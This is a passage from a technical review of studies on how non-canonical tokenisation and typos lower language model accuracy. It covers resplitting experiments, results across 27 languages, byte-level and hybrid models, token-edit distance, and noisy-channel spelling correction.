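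Average performance declined as the researchers split the text into more tokens. All three models retained more of their performance on the written-answer benchmarks than on multiple choice, where they had to answer immediately. The models wrote in normal tokens even after reading a question in single letters, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing out an answer can soon rely on the words it has already written.

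### Splits that raise accuracy

Zheng and colleagues built four tasks where they expected a different split to suit the question better, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. If a resplit improved the model's results, that would show that smaller pieces are not always worse.

| Task | Alternative split | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | single letters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
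| Find words whose initials spell a given string | single letters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The grouping of digits explains the arithmetic result. Llama's tokeniser cuts numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, the groups that people mark with commas, so each group stands for a fixed power of a thousand. This change nearly doubled accuracy although the digits were the same. The model could evidently add far better than its score with the canonical tokenisation suggested.

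Splitting text into single letters doesn't help with every spelling task, however. CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, tests how well models manipulate letters, words and sentences, and Llama's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% with letter-by-letter splitting. A split seems to help when its pieces match the units the task is about. GSM8K questions are mostly about what words mean, so splitting them into letters helps little.

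### Base models imitate, instruction-tuned models answer

All the models above had gone through instruction tuning. Base models, as the first section described, replied with misspelled text when given correctly spelled text split into single-letter tokens. To see when in training this changes, Zheng and colleagues gave instructions split the same way to OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models from successive training stages. They measured what share of the words in each reply were among the 10,000 most common English words. The share was at most 32% for the base models. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model trains on pairs of instructions and good replies.

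To see which part of that stage mattered, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways. After ordinary instruction tuning, 78.6% of the words in its replies to letter-split instructions were common English words. Training without the markers that separate the instruction from the reply reduced that share to 7.0%. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual markers. When the researchers kept the markers but replaced each instruction with the opening of its reply, so that the model only learned to continue a text, the share was 18.1%. The model apparently has to learn that the reply is a separate text, which need not match the style of the text before it.

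Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what the base model was imitating. In one, Llama-3.1-8B had to repeat a word that was split into single-letter tokens and correct any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both could identify the word. In the other, the models had to say which of two words was misspelled, for example "farmer" in single-letter tokens or "farme" in normal tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models take an oddly split word for a misspelled one, and that only the base model copies the apparent mistakes. A model that is bad at spotting misspellings would also score near 50%, so the second result would be stronger with a control in which both words had normal tokens.

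These findings create a problem for the fragmentation account. If broken tokens caused most of the damage from typos, training that helps models cope with broken tokens should also reduce that damage. But in the typo tests described in the previous section, Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points as base models did. The results may not conflict, because Zhao and colleagues measured correct answers while the other study measured fluent writing. Together, they suggest that writing fluently after reading odd tokens is a different skill from reasoning correctly about a misspelled question.

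### Larger models and longer training

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, repeated the letter-by-letter test on GSM8K with models of many sizes.

| Model | Canonical | Letter by letter | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 6.4 |
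| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 |

The loss is small for every Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters or more, but rises steeply below that size. Qwen3-1.7B solved 85.3% of the problems in normal tokens, so it could do most of the arithmetic, but it lost nearly a third of its correct answers when the words were split into single-letter tokens. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama-3.1-70B lost more than Qwen3-4B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

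Llama-3.1-8B lost 13.2 points, close to the 16.0 points that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model. The two teams used different prompts, but their results agree more closely than those of the typo studies. Zhuo and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found that the models neither commented on the odd tokens nor tried to rewrite the question in normal ones. Any repair happened inside the network, before the model wrote anything.

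Jain and colleagues looked for that repair in OLMo-2-7B at successive points of its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They used prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. For each prompt they recorded the hidden state at the last token, which is the list of numbers that represents that position in a given layer. If h₀ is the hidden state for the canonical tokenisation and h₁, h₂ and so on are those for different resplits, then the displacement of resplit number i is

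xᵢ = hᵢ − h₀.

The size of the average displacement measures how far resplitting shifts the model in a consistent direction, and the variance measures how much the displacement differs between resplits. Both would be zero if token boundaries had no effect on the model. Both fell substantially during pretraining but stayed above zero, and the average displacement grew in the final layer.

The growth in the final layer is hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues note that their final layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, which rescales the hidden states. If the displacement shrinks before that step and grows after it, part of the trend probably reflects the scale of the hidden states rather than how differently the model treats the two splits.

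A second experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers gave OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage split randomly into tokens, followed by the same passage in normal tokens, and measured how well the model predicted the normal copy. Without the first copy, the average surprise was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for each correct next token. With it, the average was about 0.06 nats, or 94%. The model had therefore recognised nearly all of the resplit passage. The resplit copy helped less earlier in pretraining, so models learn this ability gradually, even though their training text almost always comes in normal tokens.

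The benchmark scores show a less distinct change. On HumanEval, success rates on resplit and normal prompts rose together during training, and both rose most during instruction tuning. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to resplitting improves with general competence rather than developing as a separate skill.

### The letter "A" test

The experiments described so far all resplit clean text. In one experiment, Zhuo and colleagues resplit damaged text, which is closer to what happens with a typo. They were looking for ways to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted a useless character after every character of a question. Most of their tests used invisible characters, which the tokeniser keeps separate from the letters.

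Adding the visible letter A after each character turns "the" into "tAhAeA". Qwen3-30B-A3B solved only 3.2% of GSM8K problems written this way. It did better with two As after each character, although that text contains twice as much noise.

Zhuo and colleagues suspected that the cause was the tokeniser, which often merged an inserted A with a neighbouring character. The model might then receive "tA", for example, as one token, with no separate t. To test this, they gave every character its own token and ran the same texts again. The anomaly disappeared, and one A now did less harm than two.

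The characters were the same in both runs, so the difference can only come from the token boundaries. This is good evidence that boundaries can matter a great deal when text is already damaged. It also goes against the idea that splitting text into more tokens does more harm, since the model apparently did better with more, smaller tokens. The harmful tokens were those that joined a real letter to a false one.

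Ordinary typos can also produce misleading tokens. For example, most tokenisers split "all" off from "capitall", and "all" is a common word unrelated to capitals. Single letters might be easier for a model to reassemble. However, at least half the characters in the letter "A" test were noise, so its result does not show how much misleading tokens contribute when one word in ten has a typo.

### Twenty-seven languages

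English may be the easiest case for this kind of test, because tokenisers and training text both contain so much of it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. It changed the token boundaries throughout the prompt, including the instructions and answer options. The losses below are relative to the score with canonical tokenisation.

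| Model | Average canonical score | Loss, random split | Loss, letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English. The tasks differ, but the results for single languages also suggest that English is affected less. Qwen3-8B stayed close to its normal accuracy in English even with very fine splits, while its accuracy fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

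Larger models again lost less. On MGSM, the loss from random splits was 21.1% for Qwen3-4B, 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and 16.2% for Qwen3-14B, although the three models scored almost the same on normal text. The multiple-choice results for Qwen3-4B can't be used for this comparison, because the model often failed to follow the instructions and its scores rose by more than a quarter when the researchers resplit the text.

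Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to fragmentation, which they measure as the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenisation. On a multilingual set of school science questions, they calculated how well fragmentation predicted success on a resplit question, controlling for whether the model had answered the normal version correctly. In English, each extra token per word was associated with odds of success about a third as high. The link was nearly as strong in Chinese but weak in Basque and Italian. Questions with many rare words are likely to be both more fragmented and harder, so the words themselves may explain part of the link.

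Resplitting changes little in languages that a tokeniser already breaks into very small pieces. Qwen's tokeniser splits Telugu almost into single characters by default, and Ghosh and Jyothi left Telugu and eight similar languages out of their main results. On the science questions in Telugu, Qwen3-8B scored 42.7% with normal tokens and 42.0% with single characters. Gemma's tokeniser has longer Telugu tokens, and Gemma-3-12B fell from 44.8% to 36.0%. A model can lose accuracy from broken tokens only if its usual tokens are larger, so robustness to resplitting is not always a sign of good language skills. With normal tokens, Gemma scored higher than Qwen in Telugu.

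Random splits make a prompt longer, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tried splits that added no more than 5% to the number of tokens. Accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, but from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. They conclude that the damage largely persists at equal length. The Hungarian result supports this, since a few extra tokens alone are unlikely to cause a drop of nearly eight points. But the average loss over the 24 languages they list was only 2.8 points, less than half the loss from unrestricted random splits on Qwen3-8B, whose normal scores match those in this test. Splits that add few tokens probably also leave most words whole, so the experiment reduced the number of broken words along with the length.

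### One word with two token IDs

Different token sequences for the same text can also cause errors in a model's output. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and asked models to replace only those words. They tested more than 11,000 replacements by open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

A model sometimes replaced the word, sometimes repeated the same token, and sometimes produced different token IDs that spelled the original word. Ayoobi and colleagues call this last kind of output a phantom edit, because it changes the token sequence but not the text. They sort phantom edits into eight types, such as splitting "unbelievable" into three pieces, dividing an acronym, or separating a plural s. The most common type involves spaces. Vocabularies often contain a word both with and without the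 space before it, with different IDs. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits exchanged a single token for another.

According to Ayoobi and colleagues, the models treat the new ID as a successful replacement, so part of what looks like poor reasoning would be a fault of the tokeniser. To test this, they blocked the token IDs that had produced phantom edits. Phantom edits then fell to between 0% and 5% of cases, and most models also repeated the original token less often. The researchers infer that the models were already able to find a replacement.

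Each finding has a simpler explanation. A word directly after a bracket usually has a different token from the same word after a space, so a model that copies the word and drops the bracket changes the token ID without attempting a replacement. Blocking the tokens that spell the original word makes copying harder, which would produce more replacements whatever caused the copying. The study shows that models fail at a simple editing task and that larger models in the same family do not always do better, but it is weak evidence that duplicate encodings cause errors in reasoning. Ayoobi and colleagues propose testing arithmetic on resplit inputs as a next step.

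### Resplit text against mistyped text

The results so far show that moving token boundaries lowers accuracy a little in large models and a lot in small ones. Finding out how much of the damage from typos this explains requires comparing the two drops in accuracy.

Jain and colleagues compared resplitting tokens with adding typos on HumanEval, using the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. They produced 30 resplit versions of each problem at each of five rates, from 20% to 100% of the tokens, and did the same with typos that doubled a letter or replaced it with one from a neighbouring key. They calculated how often at least one of a given number of attempts produced a working program. The model did better with the typo versions than with the resplit versions for every number of attempts, and its individual attempts also failed less often on average.

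Most typos also break tokens, so this result can't mean that breaking tokens is generally worse than misspelling words. The two changes also differed in size. Jain and colleagues put typos only into the docstring, the plain-language description inside the program, but they describe no such limit for resplitting, which apparently also broke up function names and other code. On GSM8K, where both changes applied to the text of the problem, typos usually did less harm as well. But a typo changed one letter in a chosen token, while a resplit could break the token into single letters. OLMo-2-7B is also the model that resplitting hurt most in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so typos might do more harm than resplitting to a Qwen model.

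Three papers together allow a rough comparison of how much accuracy Llama-3.1-8B loses on GSM8K when every word in the question is resplit and when a tenth of the words have a typo.

| Change to the question | Measured by | Clean | Changed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split throughout | Zheng and colleagues | 82.0 | 70.3 | 11.7 |
| Single letters throughout | Zheng and colleagues | 82.0 | 66.0 | 16.0 |
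| Single letters throughout | Zhuo and colleagues | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 |
| Keyboard noise, 10% of words | Zhu and colleagues, main comparison | 69.8 | 51.8 | 18.0 |
| Letter swaps, 10% of words | Zhu and colleagues, main comparison | 69.8 | 42.0 | 27.8 |
| Keyboard noise, 10% of words | Zhu and colleagues, length experiment | 69.4 | 64.2 | 5.2 |
| Letter swaps, 10% of words | Zhu and colleagues, length experiment | 69.4 | 68.2 | 1.2 |

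In the main comparison, a typo in one word out of ten does more harm than breaking every word into letters. If the loss from resplitting is proportional to the share of words affected, breaking a tenth of the words into letters would lower the score by 1.3 to 1.6 points, less than a tenth of the 18.0 points lost to keyboard noise. In the length experiment, however, the same 1.3 to 1.6 points would be between a quarter and a third of the loss from keyboard noise, and more than the whole loss from letter swaps. The share of the damage that broken boundaries explain therefore depends heavily on which typo figure one uses.

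The lower typo figures are probably closer to the effect of misspelled words alone. Zhu and colleagues' typos could change the numbers in a problem, which resplitting never does. Hu and colleagues protected numerals and found that neighbouring-key errors lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across five models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

Hu and colleagues also provide a more even comparison, because they gradually increased the share of mistyped words until every word had an error. At that point, GSM8K scores had fallen by 30.5 to 39.7 points. Splitting every word into letters lowered scores by 13.2 to 16.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. Letter-by-letter splitting breaks words at least as finely as a typo does, yet the loss was at most about half as large. This suggests that when typos are this dense, most of the harm comes from the wrong letters rather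 than the number of tokens.

Even this limit is loose. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 82% on clean questions in the resplitting studies and about 70% in Zhu and colleagues' study, so the prompts or the marking must have differed, and a model whose answers are less certain may lose more accuracy from any disturbance. It is also doubtful that losses are proportional to the share of words changed. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words had typos and then fell quickly. If resplitting behaves the same way, breaking a tenth of the words would barely reduce accuracy.

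Resplit clean text and misspelled text also differ in their tokens. A clean word split into single letters consists of familiar tokens in the right order, and models often rebuild the word from them internally. A typo can produce misleading chunks, which the letter "A" test suggests are worse than single letters. Resplitting clean text may therefore understate the harm that token boundaries do in misspelled text. The amount of fragmentation also does not fully explain the harm. In Zhu and colleagues' length experiment, keyboard noise and letter swaps fragmented the text almost equally (0.080 and 0.079 on their measure), but keyboard noise lowered performance by four points more.

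A tighter estimate would require testing one model, with one prompt, on three versions of the same questions, which none of these studies did. In the toy vocabulary, the versions would contain "left" as one token, "left" as l, e, f, t, and "lfet" as l, f, e, t. The drop in performance from the first version to the second would show the effect of the token boundaries, and the further drop from the second to the third would show the effect of the misspelling.

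## Comparisons of models with different tokenisers and with none

Part of the damage from resplitting may occur because the input is unfamiliar. Another way to measure how much the tokeniser matters is to train several models in the same way but with different tokenisers, then test them on the same typos. The fragmentation account predicts that a byte-level model among them would lose much less accuracy than the others.

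### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen such models, each with about one billion non-embedding parameters. The models have the same architecture and started from the same random values, including the embeddings of any tokens their vocabularies share. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The tokenisers came from existing software, and each model is named after the one it uses, so "ByT5" here means a new model that reads bytes as Google's older ByT5 does.

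The main test consists of 40 easy questions with four options each, such as "The capital of France is" or "The number of legs a cow has is". Native speakers translated the questions and wrote altered versions of them. The researchers report the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy

ByT5 answered 90% of the clean English questions correctly. If it answers 77.4% of the noisy versions correctly, its relative drop is (90 − 77.4) / 90 = 0.14, a loss of 14% of its correct answers.

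On English noise, the average drop was 0.15. TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser with 32,000 entries, had the lowest drop at 0.10, and Aya, a multilingual tokeniser with about 255,000 entries, had the highest at 0.19. ByT5 is a byte-level model, so fragmentation cannot affect it, yet its drop was close to the average at 0.14. Typos and similar errors can therefore do this kind of damage without fragmentation.

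The results for each kind of noise make the byte-level model look even more ordinary:

| English noise | ByT5 | TokenMonster | Aya | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key struck | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Typos such as "doctro" | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Missing letter | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Missing spaces | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Scanning errors, such as 0 for O | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
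| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| All English noise | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one, are not typing errors, but they account for much of the gap between ByT5 and Aya. The mean of the other five rows is 0.16 for ByT5, for Aya and for the fourteen models together.

ByT5 did better on a separate category of spelling mistakes, which includes wrong vowels, phonetic spellings and common misspellings. Its drop there was 0.06, the smallest of all, compared with an average of 0.14. The English results show no such advantage for the byte-level model on keyboard errors and swapped letters, the two kinds of typo that most reasoning studies use.

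In the other four languages, noise lowered accuracy more, by 0.21 on average and by 0.18 for ByT5. ByT5's advantage was clearest in Turkish, where keyboard errors lowered its accuracy by 0.13 and the average model's by 0.24. Turkish builds long words from many suffixes, and a small error can change how a tokeniser splits them. When a misplaced space turned "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into "güns ayısı", Llama 3.2's tokeniser produced four tokens ("gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı") instead of two. In Italian, however, keyboard errors lowered ByT5's accuracy slightly more than the average model's, and in Farsi the drops were the same.

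TokenMonster's low drop is harder to explain by fragmentation, because its vocabulary is small and contains only English. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that its consistency helps, since it uses the same token for "hello" with and without a space before it, where many tokenisers use two. But TokenMonster also had the lowest score on clean English, 88%. Its relative drop of 0.10 would leave it at about 79% on noisy questions, roughly the same as Aya, which starts from 97% and has nearly twice the relative drop. A weaker model may answer only the easiest questions correctly on clean text, and typos may also affect those questions least.

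### Limits of the comparison

The test has only 1,180 English examples across 42 kinds of change, about 28 per kind, so a single answer can move a score in the table by roughly 0.04. Scores also vary with the random starting point of training. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.2 version from three starting points, the drops on English noise were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14, a range wider than the gap between ByT5 and TokenMonster. One of the models with a drop of 0.09 is also in the main comparison, where its drop is 0.15, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The data support the claim that ByT5 loses a substantial amount, but not a ranking of tokenisers that differ by a few hundredths.

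The questions also test recall more than reasoning. Each base model only had to give the right option a higher probability than three wrong ones. Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of their models could answer. This is sensible for measuring drops in accuracy, but it leaves out multi-step problems like those in GSM8K.

The most serious problem with the byte-level comparison is that the models were trained on different amounts of text. All were trained on the same number of tokens, but a token is a single byte for ByT5 and several letters for the others. ByT5 therefore saw 100 gigabytes of text, TokenMonster 216 and Llama 3.2 452. Seeing less text may have cancelled out any advantage ByT5 gained from intact input. To check whether the amount of text mattered, the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text and found that their robustness hardly changed. However,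 the four did not include ByT5, the model for which the check matters most.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser influences robustness more than the size of the model does. They trained the Llama 3.2 version at three sizes:

| Parameters | Drop, all kinds of change | Drop, English noise | Drop, other languages' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
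| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Model size has a large effect on the drop caused by noise but a small effect on the overall figure, which also includes changes such as writing the question in circled or upside-down letters. The drop on English noise was 0.11 smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, while the best and worst tokenisers differed by 0.09.

Longer training seems to help too. On the same English noise, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 0.07 and Gemma-2-9B's by 0.01, while Qwen3-8B's base model did slightly better than on clean text. These models have conventional tokenisers, so typos still break words into fragments, but a large and well-trained model can apparently handle them, at least on easy questions. The comparison does not show whether this comes from general ability or from the many misspellings in a larger training set.

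### Newer byte-level models

Reading single bytes is slow because a sentence contains several times as many bytes as tokens. Newer designs therefore read bytes but combine them into larger units inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta researchers published in 2024, starts a new group of bytes where the next byte is hard to predict. Bolmo, from 2025, is a conventional model converted to read bytes.

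Altıntaş and colleagues also ran their test on these two designs. A one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer dropped by 0.06 on English noise, compared with 0.08 for the published Llama 3.2 model of about the same size. On noise in other languages, it dropped by more than the Llama model, 0.23 against 0.18. Bolmo's drop on English noise was 0.23 for the small version and 0.11 for the large one. The small version answered only 65% of the clean English questions correctly, and all these models were trained differently, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of tokenisation itself.

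Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that grouping bytes is a learned form of tokenisation and may have similar weaknesses. Edman and Fraser (2026) provide indirect support in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. They trained models of equal depth from scratch, varying how many layers worked on bytes and how many on whole words. After extra training on letter-manipulation tasks, such as inserting a letter into a word, the purely byte-level model averaged 76.6%, the arrangement most like Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer 54.9%, and a conventional model 39.7%. They did not test typos, but their results mean that models described as "byte-level" can differ greatly in their access to spelling.

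Several other teams have compared byte-level and conventional models on altered text. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) is especially useful because it compares models trained on the same text with the same amount of computation per byte. It introduced H-Net, a byte-level model that learns during training where to divide a stream of bytes into chunks. H-Net was more robust to altered text than the conventional model, which suggests that ByT5's near-average result understates what a byte-level model can do.

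Robustness also varies among models that read bytes. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) changed H-Net's training so that the chunks started short and grew longer. They report better results on altered HellaSwag questions than with a fixed target length. Neither version has a tokeniser, so the absence of one cannot explain the improvement.

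*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tested a hybrid that builds a representation of each word from its bytes and then processes the words. The researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, on tasks where the hybrid and a conventional model scored similarly on clean text. The hybrid lost less accuracy with every kind of damage. They also put the questions in capitals, which lowered the conventional model's accuracy three times as much as the hybrid's. Capitals remove almost no information, but a tokeniser may split "LEFT" quite differently from "left", so this result is good evidence that tokenisation itself does some harm.

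The most recent result, from *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), is less informative. A new byte-level design averaged 29.00% across clean and altered HellaSwag questions, and a standard Transformer averaged 27.73%. Guessing would give 25%, so neither model could do much of the task. The averages also include clean questions, so they do not measure how much the alterations reduced accuracy.

*KOMBO* (2026) compared token sizes in Korean by testing models on whether one sentence follows from another, with typo rates from 0 to 40%. Models with multi-character tokens were highly vulnerable to typos. Accuracy still declined in models that read single characters or the letters inside them, but gradually.

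In all these comparisons, the two models differ in more than fragmentation. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) kept fragmentation equal and changed what the model learns from each token. Two models with 124 million parameters each used the GPT-2 tokeniser, so a typo produced the same tokens in both and lengthened the prompt by 8% on average. One model had ordinary embeddings, which do not record spelling. The other computed each embedding from the token's bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings had similar embeddings.

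The researchers gave both models 110 pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a single wrong or swapped letter, and checked, among other things, how often the most probable next token stayed the same. The model with spelling in its embeddings was steadier on every overall measure. Ordinary embeddings hide how close the fragments are to the intended word, which is a better explanation than the number of fragments, since that was identical for both models. Both models still failed badly on a few prompts, and the test measured whether predictions changed, not whether they were correct.

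### Counting how many tokens a typo changes

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measure how much an error disturbs the input with token-edit distance. It is the smallest number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the damaged one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, the edits for the word "left" are:

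| Change | Tokens afterwards | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Word dropped | none | 1 |
| leftr | left, r | 1 |
| keft | k, e, ft | 3 |
| lfet | l, f, e, t | 4 |

In a ten-token sentence, dropping "left" gives a distance of 0.1, while misspelling it as "lfet" gives 0.4. The distance is larger for the typo because a misspelling can replace one token with several others, whereas dropping a word removes only that word's tokens.

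Tao and colleagues measured this for five real tokenisers. The distance was 0.66 to 0.86 with 10% of letters replaced at random and 0.09 to 0.11 with 10% of words dropped, so letter noise disturbed the tokens six to ten times as much. But replacing 10% of letters damages far more words than dropping 10% of words, since a five-letter word then has a 41% chance of at least one error. The difference was smaller for a single change, with one wrong letter altering 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped word altering 1.0 to 1.7.

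The researchers then asked whether different models respond to noise in the same way. They gave 18 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, clean and damaged versions of 1,000 sentences and compared each model's next-token probabilities for the two versions. They calculated an agreement score, which is 1 when the probabilities are identical and falls as they differ more.

At each noise level, they divided the standard deviation of the models' scores by the mean score to measure how much the models differed. If the mean agreement is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.04, for example, the spread is 5%. Averaged over noise levels, the spread was 2.0% for dropped words and 4.8% for wrong letters, so the models reacted almost identically to missing words and less uniformly to misspelled ones. The spread does not measure how much accuracy the models lost.

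Tao and colleagues attribute the larger spread to tokenisation, because tokenisers split misspelled words differently. Their best evidence comes from a different type of model, which turns a sentence into one vector so that a program can compare meanings. Across nine such models, the spread under letter noise was 14.2%, but within groups that shared a tokeniser it was 5.6% and 8.6%. Models with the same tokeniser often have similar architectures and training too, which may explain part of the difference.

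The results for the 18 language models fit the explanation less well. The Qwen2.5 models use the same kind of tokeniser, yet when 10% of letters were replaced, their predictions changed by between 0.266 and 0.363 on the researchers' scale. That spread is about four fifths of the range for all 18 models, which was 0.241 to 0.363. The predictions of the two largest Qwen2.5 models changed the most, even though larger models usually lose less accuracy to typos, so a large change in the probabilities evidently need not produce a wrong answer.

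Tao and colleagues also tested this directly with CANINE, an older model that reads single characters. They further trained CANINE and three conventional models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are, then replaced 10% of the letters. CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the conventional models kept 53% on average. When the researchers dropped words instead, all four models kept between 85% and 90%, so CANINE was not more robust in general. If the comparison is fair, reading characters avoided about a third of the damage from wrong letters (17 of 47 points), and the other two thirds remained even without tokens to break.

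For this reason, Tao and colleagues call token disturbance a strong mediator (a step through which noise does much of its harm) rather than the whole cause. They found that when a dropped word and a misspelled word produced the same token-edit distance, the dropped word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. Token-edit distance doesn't measure how much meaning is lost or whether the letters are correct. For example, splitting a correctly spelled "left" into l, e, f, t gives the same distance as typing "lfet", although resplitting whole questions did less harm than misspelling them.

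### Split words and errors in clean text

Tokenisers also split many correctly spelled words, so if fragmentation causes errors, it should cause some in correctly spelled text. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* tested this on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using seven tasks. The researchers calculated a penalty for the split words in each question and tested whether the average penalty was higher for questions a model got wrong than for those it got right.

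Their most successful penalty depends on how improbable the pieces of a split word are. It is the average, over the pieces, of 1 minus the probability that the model gave each piece given the preceding text. If a word has two pieces, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The researchers double the penalty for words that carry much of the meaning, such as verbs and common nouns. A word that stays whole has no penalty.

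The highest penalty in each question was significantly larger for wrong answers in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. Chance alone would produce one or two such results. Counting the split words instead gave 12 significant results. But on GSM8K, the number of split words was significantly related to errors in only one of the four models, while the total number of tokens was related to errors in all four. Long arithmetic problems tend to need more steps, which explains those errors more simply than fragmentation does.

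Word rarity could also explain the results on the other tasks, as it could the link that Ghosh and Jyothi found between fragmentation and errors. When asked which country the Raysko Praskalo waterfall is in, all four models in the study split the name and gave a wrong country instead of Bulgaria. On a question about Helsinki, all four correctly answered Finland, although the name is a single token for only two of them and the other two split it into three or four pieces. The models probably failed on the waterfall because it was rare in their training data, which is also why its name was split.

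The penalty adds to this problem because a piece is surprising when the model gave the word a low probability, and models are worse at predicting words that were rare in their training text. The study did not compare split and whole words that were equally common in that text, so it cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity.

Replacing a word does not isolate the effect of tokenisation either. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, wrongly said that a sentence about ostriches putting their heads into the sand did not imply "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand". When "hide" replaced "bury", the model answered correctly. "Hide" is one token and "bury" is two, but the words also differ in meaning, and "Ostriches" was split into four tokens both times. The researchers describe poor tokenisation as a weak cause among many, and say they established only a correlation.

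## Tests that control which word is damaged and whether its meaning can be recovered

A typo can split a word into unusual tokens while leaving the intended word clear, or it can make a number unrecoverable while leaving tokens that look normal. Experimenters can separate these two kinds of damage by controlling which words get typos, but they first need a way to judge how recoverable each word is.

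Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, explain the usual method. A writer means a word w, and careless typing turns it into the string x. Bayes' rule then ranks the words that the writer could have meant:

P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant w, given what appears on the page. It is proportional to the chance that someone who means w will type x, multiplied by the chance that w occurs in that place. Spelling correctors used this formula decades before chatbots existed. Language models may not compute anything like it, but the formula shows how well the best possible reader could recover the intended word.

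### A noun that context settles and a number that it does not

Jurafsky and Martin use the misspelling "acress" as their example. They took typo probabilities from counts of real errors and word frequencies from a collection of about 404 million words.

| Intended word | Chance of this typo | Frequency of the word | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
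| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres (two possible typos, added) | 0.0000663 | 0.0000318 | 2.1 |

In the phrase "versatile acress whose combination", the surrounding words show that "acress" is a misspelling of "actress". Without that context, "across" is slightly more probable because it is a common word, even though the typo is 12.6 times as likely when the intended word is "actress". The two words are equally likely after "versatile", but "whose" follows "actress" with a probability of 0.0010 and "across" with a probability of 0.000006, a factor of 167. Multiplying the two factors makes "actress" about 2,100 times as probable as "across".

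Now take an invented problem in which a baker makes 48 rolls and sells half of them, so that the answer is 24. A program swaps the digits and the model reads 84. Suppose that the program damages one word in ten, and that 48 and 84 are equally likely numbers of rolls, each with probability p. The probability that the original number was 48 is then

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9p) = 0.1.

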